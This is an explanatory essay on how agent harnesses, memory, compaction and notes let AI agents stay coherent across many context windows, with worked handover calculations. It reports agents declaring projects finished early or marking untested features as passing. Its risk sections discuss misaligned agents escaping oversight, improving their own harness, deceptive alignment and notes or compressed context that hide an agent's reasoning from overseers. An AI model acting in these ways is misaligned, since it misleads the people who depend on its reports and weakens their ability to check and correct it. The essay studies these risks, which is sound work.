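# External memory, harnesses and context management as sources of long-horizon coherence in AI agents

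## Why long tasks outgrow a model's context window

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that calls it repeatedly, carries out the actions it proposes and shows it the results. Agents now write software, search the web and run experiments for hours or days at a time. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task produces far more. The software around the model compensates by keeping notes, fetching old records and shortening the history. How much of an agent's ability to keep working on a long task comes from that software, and how much from the model, is an open question. This matters for AI safety because people can change software in an afternoon, while training a new model takes months.

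### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English averages about 1.33 tokens per word. The model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that turn an input into a prediction of the next token. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them.

Each call to a model uses the same weights every time, plus the text supplied for that call. If a user mentions on Monday that the budget is 400 euros, a new call on Tuesday will not include that figure unless a program adds it to the text again. Chat products appear to remember a conversation because they send the earlier messages with each new one.

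A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can process in one call. The instructions, task, earlier messages, tool results and the model's answer must all fit within it. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compares the sizes of some context windows with the lengths of books. *The Great Gatsby* is about 64,000 tokens long and *War and Peace* about 753,000, while Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol has one of 1.05 million.

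Larger context windows are more expensive to run. In the standard design, every token can draw on every other, so a model processing n tokens has to relate n² pairs. Belcak and colleagues ran three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) on rented chips and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

### One turn of an agent loop

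Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models using tools in a loop. The program that runs the loop is the harness, often called a "scaffold". It gives the model its tools and controls what enters the context window. According to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers, the harness includes the control loop, the sandbox where tools run, the layer that reads and writes memory, and the logic for recovering from errors.

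Suppose the task is to find out why a web shop charges some customers twice. The harness assembles a context from its standing instructions, the task and everything that has happened so far, and sends it to the model. The model writes a little reasoning and then one action, perhaps a command that searches the payment code for the word "charge". The harness runs the command and adds both the command and the forty lines of code it returns to the history. Then it calls the model again with the longer history, because the second call can draw on the first only through that history. The loop stops when the model issues a finishing command or the budget runs out.

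*MEMENTO* (2026) notes that most agents append every thought, action and observation to the context. The history therefore grows with the task, while the window stays the same size. At 2,000 tokens a turn, a 200,000-token window is full after 100 turns.

A job that produces 3 million tokens, about four times the length of *War and Peace*, has to be split across many windows if the model's window holds 200,000 tokens. In compaction, each time the window fills, the harness has the model write a summary, here 10,000 tokens long, and opens a new window with it. The first window holds 200,000 tokens of new work, and each later one holds 190,000 because the summary takes up the other 10,000. The 2.8 million tokens left after the first window need 15 more windows (2.8 million / 190,000 ≈ 14.7), for a total of 16 windows and 15 handovers of work from one window to the next. This estimate ignores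 the standing instructions and the space used to write each summary. Counting the space for summaries adds one more window.

By the last handover, a 10,000-token summary replaces 2.86 million tokens. A detail from the first window reaches the sixteenth only if all fifteen summaries include it or the agent saved it in external memory, which is anything stored outside the window that the agent can read later.

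### Context rot

A task that fits inside the context window can still go wrong, because models tend to perform worse as the window fills, well before it reaches its limit. This is called context rot. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual rather than sudden.

The database company Chroma tested 18 models for its report *Context Rot* (2025), including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In one test, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats, once with the whole chat history (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant passages (about 300 tokens). Every model did markedly better with only the relevant passages. Even in a simpler task, copying out one repeated word with a single different word somewhere in the sequence, the models made more errors as the sequence grew.

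Those models have since been superseded, and the newest ones have nearly closed the gap on plain recall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a test that hides eight similar requests in one long conversation and asks for the reply to a particular one. Between 512,000 and 1 million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and its successor Astra scored 96.3%. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100%. These are the developer's own figures and cover only one kind of task. On a different task, reasoning over graphs buried in long text, *GraphNIAH* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000, though the sample is too small to establish a drop of that size.

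Recall is also easier for models than some other uses of a long text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on two of these, state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means working out how things stand after a long series of changes, such as which cup hides the ball after thousands of swaps. Pattern learning includes tasks such as predicting a chess player's next move from a long record of past games. At 512,000 tokens, the frontier models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, scored close to the maximum on recall, but on three of the state-tracking tasks they often did no better than a naive guess. Astra was not tested. The researchers also told the models not to use code, while an agent that can run code might track the state in a file. Still, an agent on a long task has to know the current state of its work, which is closer to state tracking than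 to recall.

Why does performance fall at all? Sheer length may be less to blame than it seems. A model spreads its attention over the tokens in view, and each token gets a share that depends on a relevance score. For a piece of evidence with score s,

share = e^s / (e^s + the sum of e^t over all other tokens),

where t is the score of each other token. If the evidence scores 10 and a thousand irrelevant tokens score 0, the evidence keeps 96% of the attention. Add one rival that also scores 10 and the share falls to 49%.

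*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this on five open models. Each text contained one fact, such as a secret code belonging to a river, surrounded by either neutral filler or more sentences of the same form. One of the models stayed at 96% accuracy or better up to 32,000 tokens with neutral filler, but fell to between 11% and 21% when competing sentences replaced the filler. Nearly all of the drop came from sentences that gave the same river a different code. Chroma's filler came from essays and papers on the same themes as the hidden sentence, so the length effect it found may also have been partly due to competition. Liu's models are tiny by current standards, and the task is artificial.

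Larger models show a similar pattern. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, asked models to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of about 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time. Its success rate fell to 1% with eight near-misses scattered through the list, but was 98% with the same near-misses next to the answer. Part of the drop came from limited reasoning budgets, which the models had usually exhausted when they failed. An agent's own history contains many similar near-misses, such as three versions of one file, a test that failed and later passed, or a plan and its replacement.

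In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), each doubling of the number of steps that depended on one another cut agents' odds of success by about a third. Padding the context left that rate about the same, but cutting the context down made the odds halve with each doubling. If this holds generally, some of the difficulty of long tasks comes from accumulated errors rather than the context window, and better memory would solve only part of the problem.

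### In view and within reach

Text in the window affects every token the model writes, but text in a file has no effect until the model opens the file. It will do that only if something in the window suggests that the file exists and matters. In the web shop, a note saying "never touch the live payment database" protects the database if the note is in the window, but not if it is in a folder that the agent has no reason to open.

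Belcak and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that tosses coins and must later report the result of a particular toss, such as the 412th. No summary of fixed size can hold an endless run of tosses, so an agent that relies on summaries must eventually fail. A harness that logs every toss and lets the agent search the log removes the problem, because the agent can look up tosses that are no longer in its context window. OpenAI has built something similar for Astra in Codex, its coding product, where the model can keep notes and search its earlier context windows.

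A model may need only a small part of a long task in view at once. Belcak and colleagues limited Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to windows of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, with frequent compaction, and accuracy on long-horizon tasks rose or fell by only a few points. I would not rely on this result for work lasting days.

On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding tasks, the median Opus 4.5 run reached only about 32,000 tokens with its full history in context, so half the tasks never came near the limit. A larger window did help in *EdgeBench* (2026), which covers runs of up to 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 with a 1-million-token window beat the same model with a 200,000-token window by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, although both versions could keep files and notes.

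### Coherence over a long task

Long-horizon coherence means keeping to one goal, with consistent plans and beliefs, over many steps and context windows. Chen and colleagues separate three things that people often confuse: how much text a model can attend to at once, how many steps a task requires, and whether a system retains information between steps or sessions. An agent with a small window can complete a very long task if its harness carries the right information forward. A large window alone doesn't ensure coherence, because the model may still start each session with no information from earlier ones.

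A model's ability to complete long tasks is usually measured by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites METR's results from 2025, when models nearly always succeeded at tasks that took people under four minutes and seldom at those that took over four hours. Those results are out of date, but the method is still used. A four-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model ran. Because the model needs a harness to attempt the tasks, the score measures the model and harness together.

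### Could software alone cross a threshold?

Some arguments about AI risk hold that a system with misaligned goals becomes dangerous above some level of coherence, called the coherence threshold. Misaligned goals are ones its developers did not intend and would not accept. Below the threshold, the system can do only limited harm, because gathering resources or escaping oversight takes many steps that fit together, and it keeps losing track of what it is doing. The threshold is a hypothesis, and the danger might instead grow gradually.

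A system could cross the threshold through training, which changes its weights, or perhaps through an infrastructure change to its harness or memory, which leaves the weights as they were. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of this kind of software, argues that many of the largest gains in reliability come without any change to the base model. If coherence is among those gains, a system could cross the threshold on the day somebody installs better memory software. Earlier safety tests with a weaker harness would then have measured a less capable system. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives a related reason for testing models with strong harnesses: users will build them anyway. Whether the crossing would be sudden depends partly on overhang, the ability already latent in a model that a simple addition could release.

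A system's competence at a long assigned task is different from its persistence in a goal of its own. The compaction harness that Belcak and colleagues used opens every new window with the original task. In the 16-window job above, such a harness would state the goal sixteen times, so the goal would never have to carry over between windows on its own. Nobody restates a goal that the system was not given. Such a goal might be a tendency in the weights, left over from training, which could appear in any call without memory. Memory would add the plan, including what the system has tried and what comes next. Or the goal might arise during the work and last only because the model wrote it into its notes.

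A time horizon measures the first kind of coherence, not whether a system has any goal of its own. It does bear on whether the system could pursue such a goal, because an agent that can carry its user's plan through fifteen handovers has most of what it would need to carry out a different plan.

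## Why better infrastructure might or might not cause a sudden jump

The worry that an infrastructure change could suddenly make an AI system dangerous took shape in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and hobbyists were putting it into simple harnesses such as AutoGPT, in which the model set its own subgoals and prompted itself in a loop. GPT-4 scored near the top of the human range on many standardised exams, yet it could barely carry out a many-step plan. Some AI safety writers took this gap as a warning that, if the model already had most of the skill needed for a long project, a little software might supply the rest.

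### The overhang argument

A blog post from that spring, *The Agency Overhang*, gave the gap its name. By agency its author means the ability to make and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company. A system has more agency the more steps it can manage. As applied to harnesses, the argument goes like this:

1. Language models hold skill, including skill at planning, that ordinary use does not bring out.
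2. Over long tasks, what keeps this skill from showing is mainly a lack of memory and of control over the work.
3. Software can supply both cheaply, without new training.
4. So a small addition could release a lot of ability at once.

The early evidence for latent skill comes mostly from short tasks. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024), collects several examples. On a set of small programming problems, GPT-3.5 in a simple harness beat GPT-4 without one. On SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real software, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems, and the harness of Devin, a commercial coding agent, raised that to between 14% and 23%. *Situational Awareness* also cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which found that techniques of this kind often matched the gain from using 5 to 30 times more training compute. These results show that models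 of 2023 and 2024 had skill that better harnesses could release, but they don't show how much remains in today's models.

Seth Herd, who had studied how the brain directs its own thinking for some twenty years, made the fullest case about what bare language models lacked. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) compared such a model to a person with excellent automatic language skills but no ability to direct them. One missing part is executive function, the ability to choose the next subgoal, judge whether the last step worked, notice when the work is repeating itself without progress, and return attention to the main goal. In an ordinary chat, the human user does all of this. The other missing part is episodic memory, the recall of particular past events, which a harness can imitate by searching the text files from earlier steps and pasting the closest matches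 into the context window.

Herd predicts that diagnosing failures and storing records will each make the other more useful. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. An extra call to the model can identify which step failed. If the order itself failed, the harness can look up past orders on similar websites. If the agent never found a hairbrush, the harness can look up cases where the product went by another name. The harness needs stored records to search, and without the diagnosis it would retrieve anything that mentioned hairbrushes. Either part may therefore add little on its own but a great deal once the other is in place, which could cause a sudden jump.

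The claim that these parts are cheap compares them with training new models, which costs developers billions of dollars. Anyone with access to a model can try out a new harness, and Herd expected individuals and small firms to contribute. But he cautioned that calls to the best models take time and money, that unforeseen difficulties could slow the work, and that larger models might overtake the approach. He did not expect highly functional versions within weeks, and he thought the additions alone were unlikely to make the models available at the time dangerous.

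*The Agency Overhang* counts a transition as fast if it takes weeks or months, and its author fears that people would underestimate how quickly it could happen. The post also covers new training methods and larger models, because closing the gap by any route would pose the danger it describes. Besides the limits of safety tests on a bare model, it describes a danger specific to harnesses. A model that programs well might improve its own harness, then use the better harness to improve it further, without the large computing resources that training requires. The author did not expect much from that loop in 2023 because models then programmed far worse than people, but they have improved considerably relative to people since.

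### How much of "unhobbling" is infrastructure?

Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean releasing a model's latent ability, and his examples include both software and training. Tools, harnesses and step-by-step prompting don't change the model's weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, changes them, as do his other "posttraining improvements". Longer context windows come with new versions of a model. This mixture makes it hard to tell from his numbers how much infrastructure contributes. He reports that on METR's agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and later versions with better training, tools and harnesses scored nearly 40%. The first gain came from training, and the second from training and infrastructure together, in unknown proportions.

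Aschenbrenner's most dramatic example concerns thinking time. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week gets through 240,000 tokens. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. If it could continue for millions, he argued, it would do the equivalent of months of work, even if each token were no better. It couldn't because, after a while, its reasoning went wrong or it got stuck.

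He did not think software alone would fix this. The internet contains very little text recording a person's private reasoning over a month on one project, so a model has had little chance to learn to do this. He wrote in a footnote that the ability "will require a new kind of training", and suggested in the main text that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough. Developers have since trained reasoning models in roughly this way.

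An agent may fail at long tasks because it has nowhere to keep notes, in which case better memory software helps at once. It may also fail because the model does not know what to write down or when to doubt its own plan, and better memory software does not fix that. In the second case there would still be an overhang, in the sense that a little training would improve performance a lot, but changing the harness alone would not cause a sudden jump.

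### Using up the overhang early

Paul Christiano accepted most of the mechanism but drew a different conclusion in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which he wrote in July 2023 at the request of the evaluations team that later became METR. He argued that if companies spend billions on models and only millions on agents, neglected agent research is "dry tinder". Once agents become profitable, investment rises quickly and engineers make all the easy improvements in a short time. If people build agents earlier, they make those improvements one by one while models are weaker, and fewer remain for later.

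Christiano guessed that work on agents that speeds up AI progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much for technical safety research once AI systems are very powerful, so the half day gained later would offset the day lost now. At 0.9 days the trade would be clearly good, and at 0 it would be a loss. He described himself as ambivalent about the timing alone. He tentatively guessed that better agents were good for safety overall, because he also thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, but he advised against speeding them up on purpose.

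*The Agency Overhang* rejects early building as a remedy. It argues that rushing to build agents makes people less safe, and that the way to limit the overhang is to stop training more powerful models and then study agency in weaker ones such as GPT-3. The disagreement depends largely on what the best harness could do with existing models. If it could do nothing very harmful, early experiments carry little risk and prevent a later surprise, but if it could do something catastrophic, the experiment could itself be the accident. Christiano thought that a very large overhang would make it more urgent to recognize the overhang and to slow the training of models beyond GPT-4.

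His argument also depends on agents being neglected, which is less true than it was. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, and the harness is a large part of what their customers use, so some of the overhang has presumably been used up. But a new model can bring new latent skill, so the overhang may grow back with each release, even if engineers have better tools each time.

Christiano also doubts a sudden jump because general tricks are easy to find, and several people tend to find them independently. He expects them to matter less in practice than the slow work of fitting a system to one field, such as learning what a tax office accepts or which of a company's test suites can be trusted. If most of the value comes from that work, the missing parts are easy to sketch but take much more effort to finish, and progress comes field by field.

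### Would a jump from the harness be easier to inspect?

The same amount of new ability might be less dangerous if it came from a harness than from training. A harness passes work from call to call as text that people can read and change, such as a subgoal, a plan or a note about what failed. An agent that has learned to plan through training on whole tasks may do its planning inside the weights, where nobody can read it directly. Christiano adds that a better harness lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability. He thinks this lowers the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while holding other goals, because in his view that risk depends on the complexity of whatever developers train as one piece.

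Reading an agent's notes has limits as a way to check it. Herd, who shares the hope that it will help, points out that a capable agent would write far more than people could or would read, and that nobody knows how much processing goes on behind each sentence. The text might leave out what drove a decision. If training has already given the model a goal of its own, that same model writes the notes people would use to check it.

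Developers may also abandon readable designs. A commenter on Christiano's post expected more reinforcement learning on whole tasks in complicated environments, which would move the agent's work into the model. The agent would then lose the advantage of being easier to inspect. The change would also require training rather than just new infrastructure, so it would take longer and leave developers with a new model to test.

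### Has work on harnesses paid?

A more practical objection is that if a large overhang existed, engineers who worked hard on harnesses should have found some of it. Sceptics point to METR's work on harnesses for its own tests, which they think improved performance less than waiting six months for better-trained models would have. Such small gains from skilled work are evidence against a large overhang, at least on those tasks.

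But many of those tasks, like the SWE-bench Verified tasks mentioned earlier, are too short to show what memory can do. A task that fits in one context window has no handovers, so the quality of a harness's handovers doesn't affect its score. Evaluators also have fewer people and less time than the industry will have over the life of a model. The objection is strong for short coding tasks but much weaker for projects that last days.

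### A simple model of handovers

A small calculation makes the dispute easier to see. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements. Suppose each handover keeps the task intact with probability r, where "intact" means that the next window has the goal, the constraints and the state of the work right. If errors are independent and a lost task stays lost, then

chance that the task survives n handovers = r^n.

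The number of handovers that a task survives half the time, its reach, is

reach = ln 0.5 / ln r ≈ 0.69 / (1 − r).

The reach is about 7 handovers at r = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. The 3-million-token job described earlier, which had 15 handovers, would survive 21% of the time at r = 0.9, 86% at 0.99 and 98.5% at 0.999.

Now leave the model as it is, with r = 0.9, and add a check to the harness. After each handover, a separate call compares the summary with the full record of the old window. The check catches 90% of bad handovers and has the model write them again. Of 1,000 first attempts, 900 are good and 100 are bad. The check stops 90 of the bad ones and misses 10, so 910 go through, of which 900 are good. That is 98.9%. The rewritten handovers go through the same process and come out in the same proportion. In general, with a catch rate c,

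new r = r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − c)).

The agent's reach rises from about 7 handovers to about 63 without retraining. The extra work is only about 10% more summaries, plus the checking.

The effect is simplest in odds. Before the check, good handovers outnumber bad ones by 9 to 1, and afterwards by 90 to 1. A check that catches 90% of errors multiplies the odds by ten whatever the model, and the reach is roughly proportional to the odds. A better model and a better harness therefore multiply each other:

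| Chance that one handover is good | Reach without the check | Reach with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 63 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 687 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 6,925 |

The same check adds 6 handovers for the weakest model in the table and more than 6,000 for the strongest. These figures illustrate the overhang argument, which holds that if models improve for years while harnesses stay the same, the gain from adding a check later keeps growing.

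### Where the assumptions fail

The reach of 63 handovers depends most of all on the check making different mistakes from the writer. In many harnesses the same model writes the summary and checks it. If it left out a constraint that it judged unimportant, it may judge it the same way when it checks. If half of the bad handovers contain errors of a kind that the check never catches, and the check catches 90% of the rest, the reach falls to about 12 handovers.

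The check may also reject good handovers. If it rejects 20% of them, the reach drops from 63 to 50, and the agent writes 37% more summaries than it would with no check. More generally, a check that catches a share c of the bad handovers and rejects a share f of the good ones multiplies the odds that an accepted handover is good by (1 − f) / (1 − c). When the two shares are equal, the check is no better than rejecting handovers at random, so it adds work without improving the odds.

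Rewriting works only while the original record exists. If a harness deletes the old window after each summary, it can detect that something is missing but can't recover it, so the reach stays at 7. Rewriting also can't undo some actions that errors lead to, such as deleting a customer's data. But even if the harness allows only one rewrite per handover, the reach is still about 36.

The simple formula assumes that handovers fail independently, so it can underestimate or overestimate how many jobs survive. If half of all jobs are easy and never go wrong, while the other half go wrong at 20% of handovers, the average is still r = 0.9, but 52% of jobs survive 15 handovers, compared with 21% under the formula. Damage can also build up, because each summary draws on the one before. If the failure rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with every handover, the reach is about 11 handovers,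 compared with 69 at a steady 1%.

Some evidence suggests that real decay is slower than the formula predicts. If a task succeeds half the time, doubling its length would reduce its success rate to 25% under r^n, and to only 40% at the rate that *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* measured. That study counted steps rather than handovers, but the difference is large enough to make the formula unreliable for forecasting. If long tasks fail more slowly than r^n predicts, there are also fewer failures for a better harness to prevent.

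The formula also leaves out recovery. An agent that has gone off track may recover by rereading the original request or running a test that fails. Suppose an agent goes off track at 10% of handovers and, once off track, recovers at 50% of them. Then the share of runs on track settles at 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 83%, however long the job lasts. Memory that the agent can consult again might therefore matter more than perfect summaries.

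### Steep without a break

In this model, reach is a smooth function of r, but it gets steeper as r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about 7 handovers, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 624. An evaluator who tests single handovers would need thousands of trials to tell 0.99 from 0.999 with any confidence. The difference is plain on a job with 100 handovers, where success rises from 37% to 90%.

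Suppose a harmful project takes 50 handovers. With r = 0.9, an agent would complete it about 0.5% of the time without the check and 58% of the time with it. If somebody installs the finished check all at once, the success rate passes 50% that day. If engineers develop the check over two years, the reach rises from 7 handovers with no check to 13 when it catches half of the errors and 63 when it catches 90%. The reach still climbs steeply at the end, but people can watch it happen. The shape of the curve therefore makes a sudden crossing possible but not certain, and whether one occurs depends on how large the improvements are when they arrive and whether anybody tests long tasks between them.

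The choice of metric can also create a jump. If the recovery rate slowly rises for the agent that goes astray at 10% of handovers, its reach, measured as the number of handovers before fewer than half of runs are on track, rises much faster. It is about 9 handovers at a recovery rate of 5%, about 14 at 9%, and infinite at 10%, because the share on track never falls below half. But going from 9% to 10% raises the share of runs on track at the hundredth handover only from 47% to 50%. Any measure of the longest task completed half the time, including a time horizon, could exaggerate a small change in this way.

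### The least a model must be able to do

A harness may help very little until the model is capable enough. In the table, the check takes the weakest model from 1 handover to 7, which is little use for a job that needs 50. Weak models are also likely to be poor checkers. As explained above, a model that cannot distinguish a good summary from a bad one gets no benefit from checking, however often it checks. Herd suggested that a harness could break an agent out of a loop by prompting the model to assess whether its recent work was repetitive, but this works only if the model can recognise repetition.

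As the model improves, r and the catch rate rise together, so a modest gain in skill can take the benefit of a harness from negligible to large. Christiano recalls that several people discovered chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers, within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020. He thinks it failed to spread at the time partly because few people had access to the model and partly because the technique did not yet work very well. Software can likewise exist before a model is good enough to make it useful. As *The Agency Overhang* points out, many harnesses accept any model. A harness that was useless with last year's model may therefore start to work as soon as its owner switches to a new one.

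## How notes, retrieval and compaction carry work forward

The calculation of an agent's reach treated a handover as a single event that works or fails. A real harness uses compaction along with notes, which keep selected facts in files, and retrieval, which brings back text that is no longer in the context window.

An invented project helps to show what each one does. A small theatre asks an agent to build a website that sells tickets, and the work takes two context windows. Three facts from the first window matter in the second:

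- In its first message, the theatre forbids test emails to real customers.
- At turn 5, the agent reads the manual of the theatre's payment service and learns that it accepts prices only in whole cents, so €12.50 becomes 1250.
- At turn 60, a test shows that two customers who click at the same moment can buy the same seat. The agent puts off the repair until the payment page works.

### When the first window fills

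Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens. The instructions and the task take up 4,000, and each turn adds 2,000, of which 1,400 are tool results, 400 are the model's reasoning and 200 are its commands and remarks. The harness counts the tokens and compacts the history when the total reaches a set threshold. *Compaction*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains the procedure in Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. Inspect's default threshold is 90% of the window, here 180,000 tokens, which the agent reaches after 88 turns.

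If the agent has somewhere to save files, Inspect first warns the model to store key decisions, discoveries, file paths and next steps there. A model then writes a summary, which should by default cover the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and anything else worth preserving. Inspect replaces the history with this summary, but keeps the standing instructions and the user's original request word for word. With a 10,000-token summary, the agent restarts at 14,000 tokens and has room for 83 more turns.

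The ban on test emails survives because it is in the theatre's message. The seat bug will probably survive too, since an unfinished repair is an obvious next step. The cents rule is more likely to be lost. The payment page already uses whole cents by turn 88, so the rule can look like a settled detail that the summary doesn't need. In the second window the agent builds a refund page, sends 12.50 where the service expects 1250, and the refund fails. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later.

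Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a partial safeguard. Its summary preserves design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the harness then adds the five files the agent opened most recently. If one of them is the payment code, the agent can see how to write prices. Anthropic advises developers who write their own summary prompts to test them on records of complex tasks, and to make sure the summary captures everything relevant before they cut what is superfluous.

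The choice of model to write the summary may also matter. Inspect uses the agent's own model unless the developer picks another, and one example in its documentation uses the smaller GPT-5 mini. A smaller model costs less but may be worse at judging which details the agent will need in the next context window.

When the second window fills, Inspect summarises only what came after the existing summary. The model therefore has fewer chances to lose an old fact than if it rewrote everything at each handover. But if every summary stayed at its full 10,000 tokens, fifteen handovers would leave 150,000 tokens of summaries in a 200,000-token window. An agent that works for days would eventually have to shorten its old summaries or move them into files.

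### Trimming, clearing and compaction by the provider

A harness can also make room without a summary, most simply by trimming the oldest messages. By default, Inspect keeps 80% of the messages, along with the instructions and the original request. In the theatre project, the first trim removes about 18 turns, including the one in which the agent read the manual. The messages about the seat bug stay in context for about 50 more turns before they are trimmed too. Trimming leaves recent work unchanged and needs no extra model call, but it removes messages by age, regardless of their importance.

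Clearing removes certain kinds of text from the agent's history but keeps the outline. Inspect deletes old reasoning, then old tool results. By default it keeps the reasoning from the latest turn, the latest three tool results and all the commands. If an agent opened a manual at turn 5 and the text has since been cleared, it can still see that it opened the manual, and can open it again. Clearing works well for files but badly for results the agent cannot reproduce, such as a failure in a test that fails once in a hundred runs, so Inspect lets developers exempt chosen tools from clearing.

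Anthropic offers the same method as "context editing", with separate settings for tool results and reasoning. It considers clearing tool results one of the safest forms of compaction. Clearing alone cannot keep an agent going indefinitely, because commands and remarks still accumulate. In the theatre project they add 200 tokens a turn, enough on their own to bring the agent back to its threshold after about 860 turns.

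| Method | What stays in the window | Tokens left | Turns until the next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Instructions, task, summary | 14,000 | 83 |
| Clearing | Instructions, task, commands and remarks, three tool results, one turn of reasoning | 26,200 | 77 |
| Trimming | Instructions, task, latest 80% of messages | 144,800 | 18 |

Inspect's recommended setting tries a fourth method, native compaction, before falling back on a summary. The harness sends the history to the model's provider, which returns it in its own compressed form. Inspect supports this for OpenAI's models and for Claude 4.6. UK AISI says native compaction preserves the meaning of a conversation while saving a great many tokens. A provider can also train its models to work from the compressed form.

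When the compacted context is not readable text, the theatre's developer cannot check whether it includes the cents rule, and people overseeing the agent cannot check which plans it is carrying forward. This weakens the earlier argument that people can examine an agent more easily when its ability comes from the harness. In Inspect, compaction changes only what the model sees and the harness keeps every original message, so a reviewer can still read everything that went into the compressed version, even without knowing what it contains.

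A fault in Claude Code shows what clearing can cost. Its context management kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning from later calls. Anthropic found that the agent went on working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The fault was in the software and not in the weights, so this is direct evidence that an infrastructure change can lower an agent's coherence, though complaints do not measure by how much. (Retained reasoning also affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles.)

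The faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. A change that made an agent much more coherent could presumably pass them too, because these checks cover whether the code works as its writer intended, not what it enables the agent to do.

### A harness built around notes

In principle, compaction lets an agent work indefinitely. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) reports that it was not enough. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest coding models, a harness with compaction and a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai" (Anthropic's chat website). The agent did not produce a professional-quality site and tended to fail in two ways.

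Early in a project, the agent tried to do everything at once. It ran out of context in the middle of a feature and left half-finished, undocumented code for the next session. The agent in that session had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the site to work again. Later in a project, an agent would see that much already worked and declare the job done.

Anthropic's remedy was to give the first session a different job. This initialising session prepares the project for the sessions that follow, and it leaves them four things:

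- a set-up script, which gets the project running so that later sessions need not work out how
- a list of features in JSON, a text format with fixed fields that programs can read
- a progress file, in which each session logs what it did
- a first commit in git, a program that stores successive versions of a project with a short description of each

For the clone of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry has a category, a description, steps for testing the feature and a field for whether it passes, initially set to "false". In the theatre project, one entry might be "a customer can buy a seat", with steps to open the seating plan, choose a seat, pay and check that the plan marks the seat as sold. According to AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for developers, Anthropic's team preferred JSON for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that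 format.

As Anthropic describes it, the agent starts every later session by reading the progress file and the git history, then picks one feature that does not yet pass. It runs the set-up script and checks that the basic functions of the site still work before adding anything. After building the feature, it tests it in a browser as a user would, changes the feature's entry to "true", commits the code and updates the progress file.

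In the second context window of the theatre project, the agent reads in the log that two customers can buy the same seat and that this should be fixed after the payment page. The feature list marks 31 of 200 features as passing and the other 169 as "false", so the agent would have to overlook those 169 entries to declare the project finished. Working on one feature at a time makes it less likely that the window fills halfway through a large change, and if it does, git still holds the last working version.

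But the design relies on the agent to judge whether its own work is complete. Anthropic's *Memory tool* advises marking a feature complete only after testing it from the user's first click to the final result. If the agent still marked one in twenty features complete by mistake, it would finish a 200-feature site with about ten broken features and have little reason to check them again in later sessions. The list can also omit features from the start. If the agent leaves out the theatre's refunds in the first session, the list won't prompt it to build them in later ones.

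The harness also takes time to run. *autonomous coding*, a demonstration of the same two-part design, creates 200 test cases and allows 5 to 15 minutes for each session after the first. If every session finished one feature, the site would take 17 to 50 hours to build.

Some parts of a harness also stop being useful when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company dealt with this by adding resets, which start a fresh window before the old one runs out. When the company ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the problem was gone and the resets were no longer needed. A gain from infrastructure can therefore be specific to one pairing of model and harness, and disappear when better training fixes the same problem.

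### Who writes the notes, and when the agent reads them

People can write notes for an agent too. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory in Claude Code. Users write standing instructions in CLAUDE.md files, which Claude Code loads into the context window when a session starts. The model also writes its own notes, based on the user's corrections and preferences. The theatre would do well to put its ban on test emails in a CLAUDE.md file, where it stays in view.

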